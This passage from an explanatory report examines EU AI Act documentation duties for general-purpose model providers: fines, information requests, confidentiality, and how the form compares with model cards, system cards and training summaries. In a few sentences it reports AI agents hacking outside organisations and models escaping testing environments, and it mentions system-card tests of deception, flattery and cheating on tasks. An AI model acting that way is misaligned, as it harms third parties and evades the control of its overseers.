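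If the provider is based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU also holds a copy. *Article 54*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the representative to verify that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and to keep it available to authorities for ten years after the model's release. The AI Office can therefore obtain the documentation without relying on a reply from a provider abroad.

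### Fines and procedure

A company with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million can be fined up to 3 percent of that turnover, since this exceeds the fixed €15 million. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can also demand access to the model for its own tests and require corrective measures.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure in more detail. It took effect on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests. A provider that needs more time must give reasons before the deadline, and the Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. Providers normally send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, the EU's most strictly regulated kind. If the Commission cannot open a file or verify its signature, the file counts as not received, but the sender gets a chance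 to correct the problem.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was continuing, the five years start on the day it ended. Each information request restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. Suppose a provider releases a model on 1 September 2026 with incomplete documentation and completes it on 1 March 2027. If that counts as continuing conduct and the Commission keeps sending requests, it could impose a fine as late as 1 March 2037. The Code lets the provider delete old versions of the documentation six months earlier, on 1 September 2036, so a cautious provider would keep them longer.

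Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint started the case, the Commission must first let that provider express its views.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The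 AI Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said the office had written to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports a slightly broader description from a Commission spokesman. The companies, in the United States, Europe and Asia, had to explain their safety and security measures and how they train their models. The training questions may overlap with the form, which has several fields on training and data, but they may equally concern the public training summary. Neither account mentions the form. Mätzler also reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and infers that the AI Office expected documentation to be ready.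 If that inference is right, a provider without a completed form or an equivalent record would probably have struggled to answer.

The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for ignoring the second.

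By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The form may be of limited help in such cases because signatories need the documentation ready only when they place a model on the market, so an unreleased model may have no completed form for the AI Office to request.

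### Secrecy and wider disclosure

Oliver and Bommasani explained in their note to the European Commission's draft that Article 78 protects trade secrets. It obliges recipients to respect intellectual property and confidential business information, and to secure what they receive against cyberattack. Orrick (2024) observed that the article applies to the Commission, market surveillance authorities and other bodies that apply the Act. The need for this protection is clearest for the training fields, because a competitor that learned why a provider chose its training methods and how it selected its data could skip some expensive experiments.

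The protection has limits once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can then ask a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version, and it may treat the information as non-confidential if the company fails to do so. Another provider facing preliminary findings can have named outside lawyers and technical experts inspect the unredacted file, under terms that forbid them to pass anything on. So if the Commission used one developer's form as evidence against a competitor, the competitor's outside lawyers could read it, but its own staff could not. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the lawyers.

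It is less clear whether downstream providers must keep the information they receive confidential. The draft form's confidentiality notice covered both them and the authorities, but the final notice mentions only the authorities. Under Measure 1.2, providing information to them is still subject to the Act's confidentiality safeguards. A model provider that wants to be sure downstream providers keep the information confidential would be wise to require it in the contract.

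Measure 1.2 encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation "to promote public transparency", but does not require it. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* calls for mandatory disclosure of inference consumption. The form falls well short of that, since even the figure for inference computation goes only to authorities.

The trade-secret argument seems weak for the answers in the downstream column. A competitor can become a downstream provider by planning to build a product on the model, and a provider with thousands of business customers can hardly expect a 300-word description of its data cleaning to stay secret. Publishing those answers would do the provider little harm, and smaller customers would not have to request them. The argument is much stronger for the reasons behind training choices and the methods of selecting data. Training energy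 is harder to classify. The figure would be useful to the public, but a competitor that knew the chips and their typical efficiency could use it to estimate the training computation, which only the authorities receive under the form.

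## How the form compares with model cards and system cards

Most large providers already publish documentation when they release a model, usually a model card or a system card. A model card is a short description of a model's uses, training, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, with nine sections, several of them about testing. They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, so that readers could see if a model with a good average result did poorly for one group.

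Developers now use the model card format loosely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. The paper also reviewed documents for five leading models. Google's card for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety evaluations.

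A system card is a longer report on a model's evaluations, risks and safeguards. According to Mamirov and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covered attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave, along with tests for biological risk, cyberattacks, deception and flattery. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.5 also covered studies of the model's internal workings and of its tendency to cheat on tasks.

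The table compares these documents with the form and with the public training summary, a separate document that every provider must publish.

| | The form | Model card | System card | Public training summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Authorities and downstream providers | Users and developers | Researchers, customers, the public | Rightsholders and the public |
| Force under the AI Act | Contents mostly mandatory, layout optional | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory, on a set template |
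| Main content | Design, data, computation, energy | Uses, architecture, benchmark results | Safety tests, risks, safeguards | Sources of training data |
| Common gaps | Test results, limitations | Training data, computation, energy | Training data, computation, energy | Test results, computation |
| Who can check it | AI Office | Anyone, if the provider publishes its methods or weights | Anyone, if the provider publishes its methods | Anyone, but only in part |

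Outsiders need the prompts and code to rerun a published test, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies often gave too little detail for this. The AI Office can check the form in a different way, by comparing figures that depend on one another. The training computation should roughly match two estimates, one from the parameter and token counts and the other from the chip-days. Readers can't make either estimate from a public card that gives only the parameter count.

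### What a provider can reuse

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives the best indication of how much of the form a provider could fill in from its existing publications. It drew 20 questions from the form and added one on whether the provider had signed the Code. For each of 39 models, the researchers looked for answers on the provider's website, in model cards and in technical papers. Clear information scored two points and partial information one, for a maximum of 42. The mean score was 26.9, or 64%.

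The scores in the table are theirs. The last two columns are an inference from those scores and the form's fields.

| Block of the form | Mean score | Usually reusable | Usually to be added |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 93.6% | Name, version, base model | EU release date, secure hash |
| Model properties | 97.0% | Architecture, size of open models | Size of some closed models, maximum inputs and outputs |
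| Distribution and licences | 81.2% | Licence, means of access | Full list of EU channels, licences for other assets |
| Use | 54.3% | Acceptable use policy, intended uses | Suitable or unsuitable kinds of AI system |
| Training process and data | 48.4% | Outline of training stages | Selection of data, checks for unsuitable sources, measures against bias |
| Computation and energy | 11.5% | Training computation, for some models | Energy, methods, inference computation |

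The gaps differ in how much work they take to fill. Dalerci and colleagues found no description of the kinds of AI system the model suits for 38 of the 39 models, though a provider could write one in an afternoon. For 33 models they found nothing on training energy, and a provider that never measured its chips' energy use has to reconstruct the figure from its computing records. For 20 models they found nothing on measures against unsuitable data, and only seven had full documentation of how the provider curated its data.

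The high scores are slightly inflated. For authenticity and means of access, the researchers gave full marks when the context made the answer clear, such as when an open model had a public Hugging Face page. They also included no questions on several fields, including the sources of data, the number of data points and the computation used for inference, so a provider with a perfect score would still have fields to fill in.

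Model cards can also look more complete for this purpose than they are. Mamirov and colleagues found "compute requirements" in over 90% of the Hugging Face cards they studied, which seems inconsistent with a score of 11.5%. The likely explanation is that these sections mostly describe the hardware a user needs to run the model, which would help with the form's hardware field but not with training computation.

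Developers can also stop publishing information they once disclosed. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed training computation of 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and energy use of 570 to 760 MWh, but Wan and colleagues report that it disclosed neither in 2025. To complete the form, AI21 Labs could have copied the computation figure but would have had to replace the energy range with a single value.

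### Why public scores do not measure compliance

A provider could score zero on computation and energy in *MÖVE* and still have a complete form, because providers don't have to publish the form. Many of the 39 models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, also came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to document them. Some open models may be exempt, and the smallest models may not count as general-purpose. One model in the sample has 1.7 billion parameters. By the usual formula, a model that size would need about 9.8 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

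The results give no reason to think that signing the Code leads a provider to publish more. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the other 21 averaged 26.3, but signatories received two points for signing. Without that question, their average falls to 25.6 out of 40, slightly below the others. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the signatories' lead almost entirely to the questions on use, where companies that sell access to their models need clear policies anyway. On computation and energy, signatories scored 5.6% and non-signatories 16.7%, plausibly because non-signatories released more open models.

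The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more topics than the form. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, some of which have no counterpart on the form, such as water use, carbon emissions and pay for data workers. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's authors, also helped to write the form. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the team had changed the indicators and had to collect the information itself for six companies, so the fall may partly reflect the method. Training data and training computation were again among the least transparent topics. Signatories of the code scored slightly higher, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies.

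Results like these depend heavily on what the researchers count. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says it shares no information about its training data, its models' risks or its mitigations. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score public documents and put xAI at about 80% "compliance". They gave 45 of 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, and one point to energy. Their legal baseline was Annex IV of the Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems, so a high score has little bearing on whether a provider could complete the form.

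Explicit references to the Act are an even poorer guide. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million Hugging Face cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps, as they stood in September 2026. Only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Of the roughly two million model cards, 1,012 (about 0.05%) mentioned it, and nearly all of these contained a short statement that the model complied or that someone was responsible for compliance.

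A card can contain much of what the form requires without naming the Act, and many people who upload files to Hugging Face have no documentation duties under Article 53. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues caution that not mentioning the Act does not imply non-compliance. They also found some confusion about scope. One model owner claimed an exemption because the model's training compute was below 10^23 FLOP, treating the Commission's non-binding threshold as part of the Act.

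### Test results and limitations

Public model cards and system cards cover testing much more thoroughly. The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the amount of test data but none for how the model performed on it. It also has no field for known limitations or safety tests, which fill much of a typical system card.

Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to document its testing process and results, although Section 1 of Annex XI lists neither. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, Section 2 lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk.

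The wording seems to favour a reading in which every provider documents its evaluation results and providers of models with systemic risk also explain in detail how they tested. The article describes the annex as a minimum, and Section 2 goes further than the article by requiring a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, so the two provisions are consistent. A provider of an ordinary model could still argue that it owes only what Section 1 lists, because Section 2 would seem to repeat an existing duty if everyone already had to document results. Only the Court of Justice could settle which reading is correct.

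A cautious provider would therefore keep its test results with the form and mark both with the same version number. This should take little extra work, since Wan and colleagues found that companies already tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks. A provider could attach an existing model card or system card if it covers the right version.

Downstream providers face the same problem. The documentation they receive must give them a good understanding of the model's limitations, but the form has no field for limitations, so signatories supply this information on request. For the company building an Estonian assistant, a model card with results for each language would be more useful than most of the form.

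Many model cards would not be good enough. Mamirov and colleagues found that about 65% of the Hugging Face cards they examined mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially, and that few described limitations in depth. Good test results can also mislead if the model was trained on the test questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and the form does not require companies to disclose this.

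### Models with systemic risk

For the most capable models, the Code's Safety and Security Chapter fills much of the gap. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to its duties. The chapter provides for two sets of records (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

Measure 10.1 covers what Section 2 of Annex XI requires. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and results, and its safety mitigations. The AI Office gets these on request, as it does most of the information in the form. The descriptions are much more detailed than the form, which recommends 20 words for the architecture.

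The other record is the Model Report, which signatories must give the AI Office without being asked, normally by the time they release the model. It resembles a system card but has to include much that a company might prefer to leave out:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an explanation of how the provider ran and scored each test
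- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- the safety mitigations and their limitations

The random samples let the AI Office see how the model behaved, whereas a company writing a system card can choose its examples. For its most capable models, a signatory must also normally send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month.

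A system card could supply much of this material, but signatories must give the AI Office the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires. Under Measure 10.2, they publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from the summary. A published system card could probably serve as this summary if it described the risk assessment and the mitigations.

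The chapter requires evaluations only for systemic risks, including attacks with biological or chemical weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider could follow it fully without recording other results, such as how well its model translates. If Article 53(1)(a) requires all evaluation results, providers that follow the chapter would still have to add those. xAI, which signed only this chapter, has promised the AI Office its safety results but has to find its own way of documenting data and energy use.

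### The summary that every provider must publish

The public training summary is the only one of these documents that Article 53 requires every provider to publish. Its template has three parts, which cover the model and its provider, the sources of data, and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. A provider can copy the types and sources of data into the form, which uses the same six categories, but must also describe how it selected and cleaned the data and give precise amounts.

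*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began to apply. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries from 28 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The increase suggests that the start of enforcement in August led providers to publish more summaries, although they also released many new models during the year.

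The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. Most are from companies that have published summaries for other models, but the researchers found none from IBM, Writer, Almawave or ServiceNow. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores on the 2025 transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney, which shared last place, have both published summaries. If the tracker is right about which models need a summary, a company can disclose a lot voluntarily and still miss a specific legal duty. The researchers call their analysis of which models need one preliminary.

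The quality of the summaries varies widely. AI Accountability Lab grades each one from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. One summary from the small French developer Pleias got A+ on both. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ and D+, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

The researchers may have failed to find some summaries that do exist. They describe finding the documents as their largest challenge, because providers don't publish them in a consistent place or format. Providers could solve this with almost no effort by linking to the summary from the model card.
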